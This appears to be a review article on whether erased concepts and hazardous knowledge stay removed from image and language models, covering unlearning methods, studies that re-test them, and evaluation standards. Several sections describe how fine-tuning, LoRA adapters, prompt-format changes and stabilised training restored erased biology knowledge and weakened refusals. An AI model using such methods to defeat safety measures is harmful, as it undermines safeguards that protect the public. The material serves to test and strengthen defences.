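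Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with selective gradient masking. In their main experiment, they trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved a small part of each layer for the topic, including 64 of its 4,096 neurons. On articles labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved weights. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. On the remaining articles, which had no label, they updated all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

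This method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to change them too. The team measured the effect by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

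The Wikipedia model also resisted fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues measured how many tokens of biology text each model needed to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. The RMU model needed 13 million. The model trained with selective gradient masking needed 92 million, as did a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so 92 million is about two thirds of what an ordinary model would have read on the subject.

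Some of this resistance may come from general damage, since the masked model was slightly worse on other subjects. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early to make them equally weak, it recovered at about the same rate as one with a less strict filter. Their models were also too small to answer the WMDP questions, so they could measure only how well the models predicted text.

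### Making a topic harder to learn than before

Filtering gave almost no protection in a similar test on medicine. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data for a model of about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

They then added a step to the training itself, making one gradient ascent update on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed after every 50 ordinary updates. The table compares how much text was needed to restore each subject in the two studies.

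| Study and subject | Defence | Tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | RMU | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Filter for biology only | 85 |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Filter for biology and related subjects | 92 |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Selective gradient masking | 92 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | Filter for whole documents | 0.10 |
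| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | The same filter, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | Filter for individual words | 0.23 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | Document filter and gradient ascent during training | 2.09 |

The filters look hundreds of times stronger in one study than in the other. A likely reason is that Shilov and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia articles, the same kind of text as in the training data, while the models in the medical study trained on educational web pages and were tested on predicting research papers. Brief fine-tuning can teach a model the style and vocabulary of research papers, which may be enough to reach the target before the model has learned much medicine. The number of tokens needed for recovery is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how recovery was tested.

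Comparisons within the medical study are more reliable. Gradient ascent during training multiplied the training needed for recovery by 20 compared with filtering alone, but by only 3 in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters. The suppressed model was harder to teach than one never trained on the removed documents, so a developer can in principle make a concept harder to restore than if the model had never learned it. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text.

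### The price of leaving something out

All these methods except UNDO must begin before or during the main training, so a developer who discovers a problem afterwards must train a new model. One run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU hours, and the computing contract for all of the project's training runs came to $476,000. Leading models cost far more to train. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may not find out that a filter has failed until the end of a long run. Selective gradient masking also slowed training by 5% to 6%.

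Filters also remove useful knowledge. In one test, more than half of the documents flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' word search were harmless. In the medical study, filtering barely changed how well the model answered general questions but made it noticeably worse at biology, which a medical researcher would need.

A company that keeps its weights private can avoid some of this loss by offering two models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users, and finds that the developer could add the filtered material later without retraining from scratch. Selective gradient masking produces both versions in one training run, because the model is complete until the developer deletes the reserved weights.

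Changing the training data can't affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month from one website. OpenAI could stop distributing it and release a better-filtered successor, but anyone who wanted the knowledge the successor lacked could keep using the old copy.

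## Why do claims of robust erasure fail when others test them?

Many claims of robust erasure fail because the developers tried only a few versions of each attack, and a small change can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* when they re-tested two defences for language models. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and Representation Noising (RepNoise) trains a model to turn harmful questions into activations that resemble random noise.

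RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers claimed that their model could resist up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues tested the models the two teams had released, using only fine-tuning attacks, which both teams had said their defences could withstand.

### Running the same attacks again

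The order of training examples in fine-tuning usually depends on a number called the random seed. RepNoise's developers used the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

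They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR, measuring recovery with the WMDP biology questions. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, not far from the model's score of about 70% before TAR. If an attack works one time in five, a developer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker who tries it five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once.

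The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced both teams' own fine-tuning programs with a popular public one. RepNoise's program had trained the model to predict padding, the filler added to make texts the same length, so part of each attack taught the model something useless.

The researchers then looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients were extremely large at the start of fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect the resulting updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they stabilised the early steps with standard techniques, the attack worked consistently with almost no extra computation. This suggests that TAR had made the model hard to train but left much of the knowledge in place.

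Fine-tuning a TAR-trained model on text it was meant to remember also restored much of its accuracy. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model still had the knowledge. However, the text came from a biology collection, so it may have taught the model some of the answers. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to make the model answer many harmful questions again, but this test measures the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

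Qi and colleagues recovered some of the first TAR model's knowledge without fine-tuning it. The standard WMDP test considers only which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most likely to come next, and the model scored 24%. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and let it write full answers. When people or another language model read those answers to identify the chosen option, the model's accuracy was above 45%.

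### What TAR's developers corrected

In October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in *tamper-resistance*, their public code repository, that the training text meant to preserve the model's general abilities contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to forget. They cleaned the data and released a second model. Qi and colleagues confirmed that changing the prompt format no longer raised this model's score. But their repeated fine-tuning attacks had also used this model, so cleaning the data had not protected it against those attacks.

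Tamirisa and colleagues also found why their own tests had missed the effect of the random seed. A software bug had replaced their chosen seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented text in orders that the simulated attacks had used during training. After fixing the bug, they too found that results varied at 1,000 steps. The published paper therefore claims robustness for 500 steps, where results were consistent for nearly all of their attacks.

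In the corrected tests, average accuracy on the biology questions after an attack was 35.2% with TAR, 64.9% with RMU and 70.5% with no defence. TAR still did much better than the alternatives, but the attacks were shorter than its developers had first claimed.

### Too few kinds of attack

Testing an attack at only one setting can make almost any defence look strong. For example, in the relearning experiments from *Distance Is Not Enough*, a tester who used only very small or very large updates might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

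A defence may also work only against attacks like those its developers trained it to resist. One attack on an earlier version of TAR, which used both retained and forgotten text, raised biology accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the training, the figure fell to 29.7%. They see this as evidence that developers can fix weaknesses as they find them. But the lower figure is little evidence that the defence resists attacks they have not thought of. None of the attacks simulated in training used LoRA adapters, and two LoRA attacks still raised the final model's accuracy to 68% and 62%.

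The same thing happened with the image method Receler, which was trained against adversarial prompts and resisted them well, but not textual inversion.

Averages can hide these failures, because an attacker can choose the method that works. The 26 biology attacks in TAR's corrected tests left accuracy at 35.2% on average, but six of them raised it above 50%, while 18 left it at 30% or lower. The average also depends on how many weak attacks the developers include. If they added 24 attacks that left accuracy at 25%, the average would fall to about 30% without any change to the model. As Qi and colleagues point out, 20 of the 28 attacks in the original tests were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, and only two used LoRA.

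### Scores that measure the wrong thing

Even a strong attack is uninformative if the classifier can't recognise the concept. Liu and Zhang included cassette players among their ten erased objects, but their classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.75% of images from the unedited model, perhaps partly because its categories also include "tape player". If the unedited model drew a cassette player every time, an edited model that still drew them half the time would score about 3.4%, which would look like almost complete erasure.

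This also affects their estimate of how quickly an attacker can restore a concept. They timed their attacks on the cassette player, which took an average of 245 seconds with DreamBooth and 369 seconds with reversed ESD. After these attacks, the classifier recognised a cassette player in at most 10% of images, so the times are hard to connect to a measured level of success.

Classifiers can also make the opposite mistake. In Lu and colleagues' test with a missing square, the classifier could have recognised a church from the part of the picture they supplied.

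Damage to the model can also look like successful erasure. Qi and colleagues ran a wider range of tests on both TAR models than the developers had. The table gives scores in percent, and a higher score in the last row means that the model complied with more harmful requests.

| Test | Original model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
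| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

TAR lowered the model's MMLU score by about ten points, but other tests showed that the model could barely do school mathematics and had become worse at refusing harmful requests. The second model often wrote nonsense even when asked simple questions such as "What is microbiology?"

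Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model also does badly on other subjects. They consider this acceptable because preserving those abilities is the attacker's responsibility. Their argument is fair if the aim is to stop someone from obtaining a useful model. But if the attacked model fails at everything, its low biology score is poor evidence that its knowledge of biology was erased.

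Multiple-choice tests can also miss knowledge that a model still has, because unlearning can disrupt its ability to pick the right letter without removing what it needs to write the answer. This seems to have happened with the first TAR model. The tests can overstate what a model knows, too. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scores well above chance.

### Do results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 apply to newer models?

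Much of the evidence on image erasure comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including all of Liu and Zhang's results and Lu and colleagues' comparison of seven methods. ESD-x and UCE edit that model's cross-attention layers, but newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image together in shared attention layers. Developers have to adapt these methods for such models, and the adapted versions may be stronger or weaker. The ranking of methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore a poor guide to which will work best on newer models.

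Erased concepts can also return in newer model designs. Xiang and colleagues used inversion to recover parachutes from PixArt, and Tae and colleagues used fine-tuning to bring back Picasso's style in FLUX. Farashah and colleagues found that their own method resisted input attacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 better than the alternatives.

There is less evidence about whether harmless fine-tuning restores concepts in these models. Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated their experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but its image network is much like that of version 1.4. We can also conclude little from the results about autoregressive image models, which have no denoising process for an attack such as *TINA+* to run backwards.

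Still, erasure fails mainly because an edit can change how a model responds to a name without removing its ability to draw the thing, and this problem does not seem specific to one design. Language models are built very differently from Stable Diffusion, but they also recover knowledge after brief or unrelated fine-tuning. Suppression is therefore probably not limited to old image models, though the success rates from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over.

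### How much does a defence raise the cost?

Defenders can reply that no safeguard would survive an attacker with unlimited resources. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will use much less computation than it took to train the model, since someone with that much could train their own model without safeguards. They accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, but say it is meant to increase the resources an attack requires. Casper and colleagues also think the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

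People already judge safes by the attacks they can withstand. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. TAR's revised claim also sets a limit, of 500 steps, but LoRA, one of the most common fine-tuning tools, defeated TAR within it.

The protection a defence offers depends on the easiest attack that works. In one of Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, a model protected by an older unlearning method began to recover its knowledge in fewer than 20 steps, while TAR resisted the same attack for all 1,000. TAR therefore increased the number of steps needed at least fiftyfold. The increase is much smaller for an attacker who uses LoRA. Some attackers may not need to train the model at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate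 its prompts or internal representations with much less effort. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that simple attacks remain a problem for this kind of defence.

Qi and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive attack on TAR took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 2.3 hours on a data-centre graphics card performing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training the original eight-billion-parameter model on some 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, nearly 300,000 times as many. The attack therefore used far less computation than the limit that TAR's developers had in mind.

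An attack takes data and skill as well as computation. Qi and colleagues had the datasets that TAR's developers had used, and they knew how to diagnose a failed training run. Someone with less skill or worse data might spend much longer on the attack or give up. Deterring such attackers is a benefit, but it may not last, because one skilled person can restore the knowledge and share the weights with everyone else.

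A defence that a determined attacker can break may still stop people from restoring erased knowledge by accident. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics, its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on the WMDP biology questions. The model could apparently be adapted to economics without restoring much of the erased biology knowledge. Adapting it to biology might restore more, since Qi and colleagues recovered much of that knowledge by fine-tuning more intensively on biology text that the erasure was meant to preserve.

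## What test could justify a claim of durable removal?

To justify a claim of durable removal, a developer must show that attacks within a stated budget fail to restore the concept, and that teaching the concept to the erased model takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never learned it. Neither requirement has a standard test. Casper and colleagues note that the field lacks agreed procedures even for measuring how open models respond to tampering, so developers have to combine methods from several sources.

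### Fix the claim before the testing starts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) describes five steps for developers. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against which attackers, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Some of the safeguards the institute considered block people from using a system. Developers who release open weights can't block access this way, but they can follow the same steps.

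Suppose a developer wants to claim that it has removed Van Gogh's style from an open image model. The table shows what it could commit to in advance. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to justify each one.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | The attacker has the erased model's weights but not the original's |
| Budget | 500 pictures, 5,000 training steps, $1,000 of computing and two weeks of an expert's time |
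| General ability | The attacked model keeps at least 90% of its score on other styles and objects |
| Failure, if the attack supplies no examples of the style | A named classifier recognises the style more than one percentage point more often than in a never-learned control |
| Failure, if the attack supplies examples | The erased model relearns the style for less than 80% of what it costs the control |

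The claim needs two failure thresholds because some attacks teach the model the style. An attacker with 500 Van Gogh paintings could probably teach it to any good image model, including the control, so every model would fail a fixed limit on how often the style returns. If the attacker trains only on photographs of fish, any difference from the control has to come from what remains in the erased model's weights, so a fixed limit makes sense.

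Thresholds should also be connected to harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), summarised in the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, offers one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, testers first measure how long people would need to get around the safeguards. The developer then estimates how much harm people would do without the model, how much they would do with an unprotected one, and how many would give up if misuse took longer. If 1,000 people would misuse a model when it took an hour, but only 50 when it took a month, a safeguard that raised the time from an hour to a month would deter 95% of them.

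That reasoning fits a company that runs its own model better than one that publishes the weights. With open weights, one restored copy can serve everyone, so the developer should base the budget on the most capable person likely to publish one rather than on the typical user.

### Search for the attack that works best

Testers should then try to restore the concept through the model's inputs, by fine-tuning it, and by changing its weights or activations in other ways. They should fine-tune on the concept itself, on related and unrelated material, and on mixtures of these, using LoRA adapters in some runs and updating all the weights in others. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, including deleting or rounding weights, merging two models, and training a new model to copy the old one, but they note that researchers have not yet studied these as deliberate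 attacks on tamper-resistant models.

Testers should search over the settings of every attack. *TamperBench* offers a workable approach, trying 40 settings per attack and limiting how much general ability the model may lose. When Hossain and colleagues raised that limit from a tenth to a fifth, the attacks did more damage to the safeguards, so testers should report results for more than one limit.

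Choosing the best of many runs can also exaggerate an attack's success. A model that guesses on 100 four-choice questions scores 25% on average, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The best of 40 such runs would score about 34% by luck. A tester should still keep the most successful run, since an attacker can do the same, but should then measure that model again on questions or prompts that weren't used to choose it.

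If every attack leaves the model unable to do anything useful, the developer can fairly claim that the attacker gained nothing, but not that the erasure removed the concept.

### Measure the model throughout the attack

Two models can finish an attack with the same score even though one held out for 400 steps and the other for 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test models every 100 steps and calculate a score at each point:

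TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong after t steps, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Their overall measure, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under this score during the attack:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

where T is the length of the attack. The published values correspond to an attack whose length counts as 1, so they are averages over the attack.

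Suppose two models have a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack. Safety falls from 0.75 to 0.35 in both, at step 400 in the first and at step 50 in the second. The first model scores (400 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.21)/500 = 0.40, and the second scores 0.23. Because the formula multiplies safety by capability, a model that is safe only because it can no longer do anything well gets a low score.

Dahlgren and Muhamed applied four fine-tuning attacks to 11 models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, scored highest at 0.358. Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training, and 0.297 with representation rerouting. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the main table, although the text gives 0.161. Its capability averaged only 0.144, while its safety averaged 0.917, meaning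 it got almost 92% of the safety questions wrong. Guessing would get 75% wrong, which suggests that the TAR model often failed to give a valid answer.

The differences between the other Llama models are too small to mean much. Each test had only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to five percentage points, and the defended and undefended models came from different Llama releases.

The integral is useful for comparing models but unsuitable as a pass mark. An attacker can stop at any step and keep that version of the model, so a model can have a good average despite a complete recovery near the end. The first model in the example lost its protection at step 400 and still got the higher score. To claim durable removal, the developer should report the worst version that kept its general ability, along with the steps, data, computing, and working time needed to produce it. Regular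 checks also matter because Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes got worse and then temporarily recovered.

### How much a clean result proves

If testers make 300 independent attempts to produce Van Gogh's style and all of them fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. When that rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 attempts gives

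p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For other large numbers of attempts, 3/n gives nearly the same answer. A single success in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker. At that rate, someone who tries 200 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is at most 5%, the developer would have to show that the success rate per attempt is at most about 0.026%, which takes roughly 11,700 attempts without a success.

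The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 images came from ten prompts with 30 images each, and a prompt either always works or never does. The test then had only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit on the share of working prompts is 26%. Tests of fine-tuning attacks also tend to have few attempts, because each run takes a lot of compute. Five failed runs are consistent with an attack that works 45% of the time, and bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 failures with no successes.

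The limit rises further if the classifier misses some pictures. Suppose it recognises only half of the pictures in Van Gogh's style. If testers have shown that it recognises the style in at most 1% of the model's output, the true share could be as high as 2%. Testers can estimate the miss rate by running the classifier on genuine examples, and the false alarm rate by running it on the control's output.

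The limit covers only the kinds of attack the testers sampled, however many attempts they make. Three hundred failed attempts with one prompt-search program are no evidence about textual inversion, and 10,000 more wouldn't change that. Attackers also don't choose their methods at random. So the variety of attacks matters as much as the number of attempts, and statistics can't replace someone trying to think of an attack the developer missed.

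### Tell recovery from fresh teaching

Suppose a developer tries to remove economics from a language model that originally answers 70% of a set of economics questions correctly. After a fine-tuning attack, the erased model answers 65%. The knowledge may have survived in its weights, or the attacker may have taught it again. To find out, the testers run the same attack on a never-learned control, which then scores 31%. With these invented numbers, the recovered share is

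(65 − 31) / (70 − 31) = 34/39 ≈ 87%

The control's score reflects guessing and anything the model learned from the attack. The other 34 points come from knowledge the erasure didn't remove, and they make up 87% of the difference between the original model and the control. If the attack also changes the original model's score, the testers should replace the 70% with that model's score after the attack.

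The calculation works best when the attack teaches the model little. If the control had reached 60%, the recovered share would be 5/10, or 50%, and a two-point error in any score could change it a lot. Testers can keep the control's score low by training on some facts and asking about others, as Deeb and Roger did. For images, a developer could erase ten painters' styles, let the attacker train on pictures by eight of the painters, and check whether the other two styles return.

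Even a low recovered share needs a margin of error. If the erased model had scored 33% after the attack, the share would be 2/39, or about 5%. With 500 test questions for each model, the true share could be as high as 17% from sampling error alone. A developer who has promised a share below 10% would need more questions.

When an attack uses enough examples to bring the control up to the original's score, the recovered share stops being useful, and the testers should compare how much training each model needs to reach the same score. If the erased model reaches 60% after 100 steps and the control needs 4,000, the erased model relearned economics in a fortieth of the steps it takes to learn it for the first time. Removal requires the two models to need about the same number of steps. The testers should search for the best settings for each model separately, since a control can look slow only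 because the settings suit the erased model. They should also train more than one control if they can.

For a large model, even one control may cost too much. The developer could instead repeat the erasure on a smaller model and train a control of that size, though the result might not carry over to the large one. The developer could also compare how quickly the erased model relearns Van Gogh's style with how quickly it learns the style of a painter whose work appeared after its training data was collected. Some styles are harder to learn than others, so this would take several painters of each kind. Attacks that add almost no information, such as rounding the weights, can reveal suppression without any control. If they fail to recover the concept, the developer still doesn't know whether it is gone.

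### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

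OpenAI's researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained it to perform as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with the ability to run programs. They were estimating how dangerous the model could become, so they compared the result with other models instead of a control.

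In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that also had a browser. Cybersecurity training helped little. The gain on the hardest set of hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and none of the models completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of that set, which might be feasible for someone working offline.

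OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This kind of test can inform a decision about whether to release a model, but it can't establish removal, because a model might retain everything its developer tried to erase and still be too weak to cross a danger threshold. The study also fell short of a worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that they did not continue pretraining on the filtered-out documents. They did not fine-tune the rival models either, so the study understates what an attacker could already do with those. Finally, as the researchers point out,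 comparing each new model with existing ones can allow a series of releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

### Bring in outside attackers and plan the re-test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) ranks careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. It calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

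To test a claim of durable removal, the outside team should receive the weights, the erasure code, the control and the agreed budget, and should design its own attacks. Rerunning the developer's attacks would catch bugs and unlucky runs but miss methods the developer never considered. In the gpt-oss study, SecureBio tested models that OpenAI had fine-tuned itself, which provided a useful outside measurement, but OpenAI still chose the attack.

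The claim should also name the events that would require new tests. The UK AI Security Institute lists the discovery of new ways to draw out a model's capabilities or get around its safeguards as a reason to test a system again. A developer of an erased model should add any new version of the weights, including a rounded one, and any large fall in the price of computing, since the same budget would then buy a stronger attack. Limits on computing while a model runs also matter, since the Institute reported in 2026 that raising them changed the measured capability of AI agents.

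Between full re-tests, a developer can pay outsiders who report successful attacks. A company that runs its own model can then improve the safeguards, while one that has released the weights can at least withdraw the claim and warn anyone who relied on it.

### Testing for content that nobody may generate

Most of these tests require someone to look for the erased concept in the model's output. But even attempting to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States and many other countries, whatever the tester's purpose.

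One alternative is to apply the same erasure method to a harmless proxy concept with a similar structure, then run the full set of attacks on that. Creţu and colleagues used such a proxy, children wearing glasses, for data filtering. If an attack restores the proxy, the developer has good reason to distrust the method. If none does, the support for the method is weaker, because the real concept may be easier to restore. The test also uses a separate copy of the model with a different edit, not the weights the developer plans to release. A failure to restore the proxy would be more convincing if it held for several proxies, including some chosen because they are hard to erase.

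Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity without generating an image. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Gaussian probing that does this for LoRA adapters. The method is intended to let websites that host adapters find illegal ones before anyone downloads them.

The program adds an adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise with no prompt. It runs the denoising process, records the activations in chosen layers, and never decodes the result into an image. It then averages the activations over T denoising steps and m samples of noise:

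Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σ_j Σ_t H_t(Δ; ν_j)

Here Δ is the adapter's change to the weights, ν_j is one sample of noise, and H_t is the activation at step t. An adapter that specialises a model in something should shift these averages in a characteristic way. The researchers train a simple classifier to recognise this shift, using adapters whose purpose they already know.

The researchers could have trained a classifier on the weights themselves, but an attacker can easily disguise those. In a sample of more than 1,000 public adapters, the ones for adult content tended to have larger weight changes. When the researchers rescaled the changes to hide this difference, the chance that a weight-based classifier would rank a random adult adapter above a random harmless one fell from 92% to 83%. With Gaussian probing, that chance rose slightly, from 92% to 94%.

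Authorised organisations enabled the team to test the method on adapters specialised for child sexual abuse material without handling any such images. The method identified all 18 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for its successor SDXL and all 74 for FLUX. It also wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for FLUX.

Zewe's MIT News article, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes this as 100 percent accuracy, but the samples were small. By the same calculation as for the 300 failed attempts, missing none of 18 adapters is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 15%. The limits are about 8% for SDXL and 4% for FLUX. False alarms could also burden a large website, since a rate of 4.21% would produce about 4,200 for every 100,000 harmless adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the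 results as evidence that the groups can be separated, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

The method detects adapters trained directly on harmful material. It does not cover harmful abilities that arise from combining adapters or merging models, and the team tested only one way of evading it. They leave base models to future work, so nobody has yet shown that the method can detect whether an erased base model still holds a concept.

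Even if probing could be extended to base models, failing to detect the knowledge would not prove that it was removed. Classifiers that read an RMU model's activations did little better than chance, even though brief fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore most of the knowledge. A probe may find nothing because it tests for the wrong pattern.

### Does any formal guarantee exist?

A mathematical guarantee could in principle cover attacks that nobody has thought of. The closest existing idea is certified unlearning, which concerns the deletion of particular training examples. It requires the unlearned model to be almost indistinguishable from one retrained without those examples. For every set S of possible models,

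P(unlearned ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained ∈ S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match. The probabilities come from randomness in training and unlearning.

This would be a very strong form of durable removal. No attack that starts from the final weights, including fine-tuning and methods not yet invented, can make the two models differ by more than the formula allows. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, an attack that succeeds against the retrained model 5% of the time can succeed against the unlearned one at most about 5.5% of the time.

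Large generative models are hard to fit into this framework. Many proofs assume that the training error is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's error has many separate valleys. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some methods avoid this assumption but need a known limit on how sharply the error can curve, which effectively excludes modern networks. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests that its results should extend to some non-convex problems, but leaves open whether transformers, the design behind most language models, meet the conditions.

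The survey *SoK* (2026) describes newer methods that add carefully chosen noise during fine-tuning and need fewer assumptions. Most of the guarantees it covers still apply to listed training examples, so they suit removing a person's photographs better than removing a painting style. If the list is incomplete, an unlearned model could perfectly match a model retrained without the listed examples and still produce the concept.

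For image models, *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from the concept instead. It presents SCORE, which tries to minimise the mutual information between the concept and the model's outputs, or how much one reveals about the other. In the paper's tests on Stable Diffusion and FLUX, SCORE erased concepts more thoroughly than ESD, UCE, MACE and EraseAnything. But the measure covers only outputs, so a good result would not rule out recovering the concept by fine-tuning.

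*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closest to a certificate for concept erasure. Its method searches a continuous region of text embeddings around the concept for inputs that bring it back, checking both the text and the finished images. It then calculates a statistical upper limit on the chance that adversarial prompting within that region will restore the concept. The researchers applied it to six erasure methods on two image models, with artistic styles, celebrities and sexual imagery as targets. This limit covers far more inputs than a fixed list of prompts, but it applies to a model whose weights don't change. No comparable certificate yet covers an erased image or language model after fine-tuning.

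## What do regulators require, and what can a developer tell them?

Since 2 December 2026, a company that offers a general image generator in the European Union has usually needed safeguards to stop the generator from producing two kinds of sexual imagery. Because the rule concerns what a system produces rather than what its weights contain, suppressing a concept can be enough if the suppression is reliable. How reliable it must be depends partly on what someone has to do to defeat it, and the law is clearer about attacks that use prompts than about those that use adapters or fine-tuning.

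### The new European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that AI tools can produce such material without starting from a photograph of a real child.

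Paragraph 1a limits when the ban applies to a provider, meaning a company that supplies the system. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce the prohibited material, as a "nudification" app is. The provider of a general image generator breaks it only if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
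- Someone can produce it without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and correct reported misuse.

A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses the system, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of producing prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the ban may not apply to a private individual, although criminal law still can.

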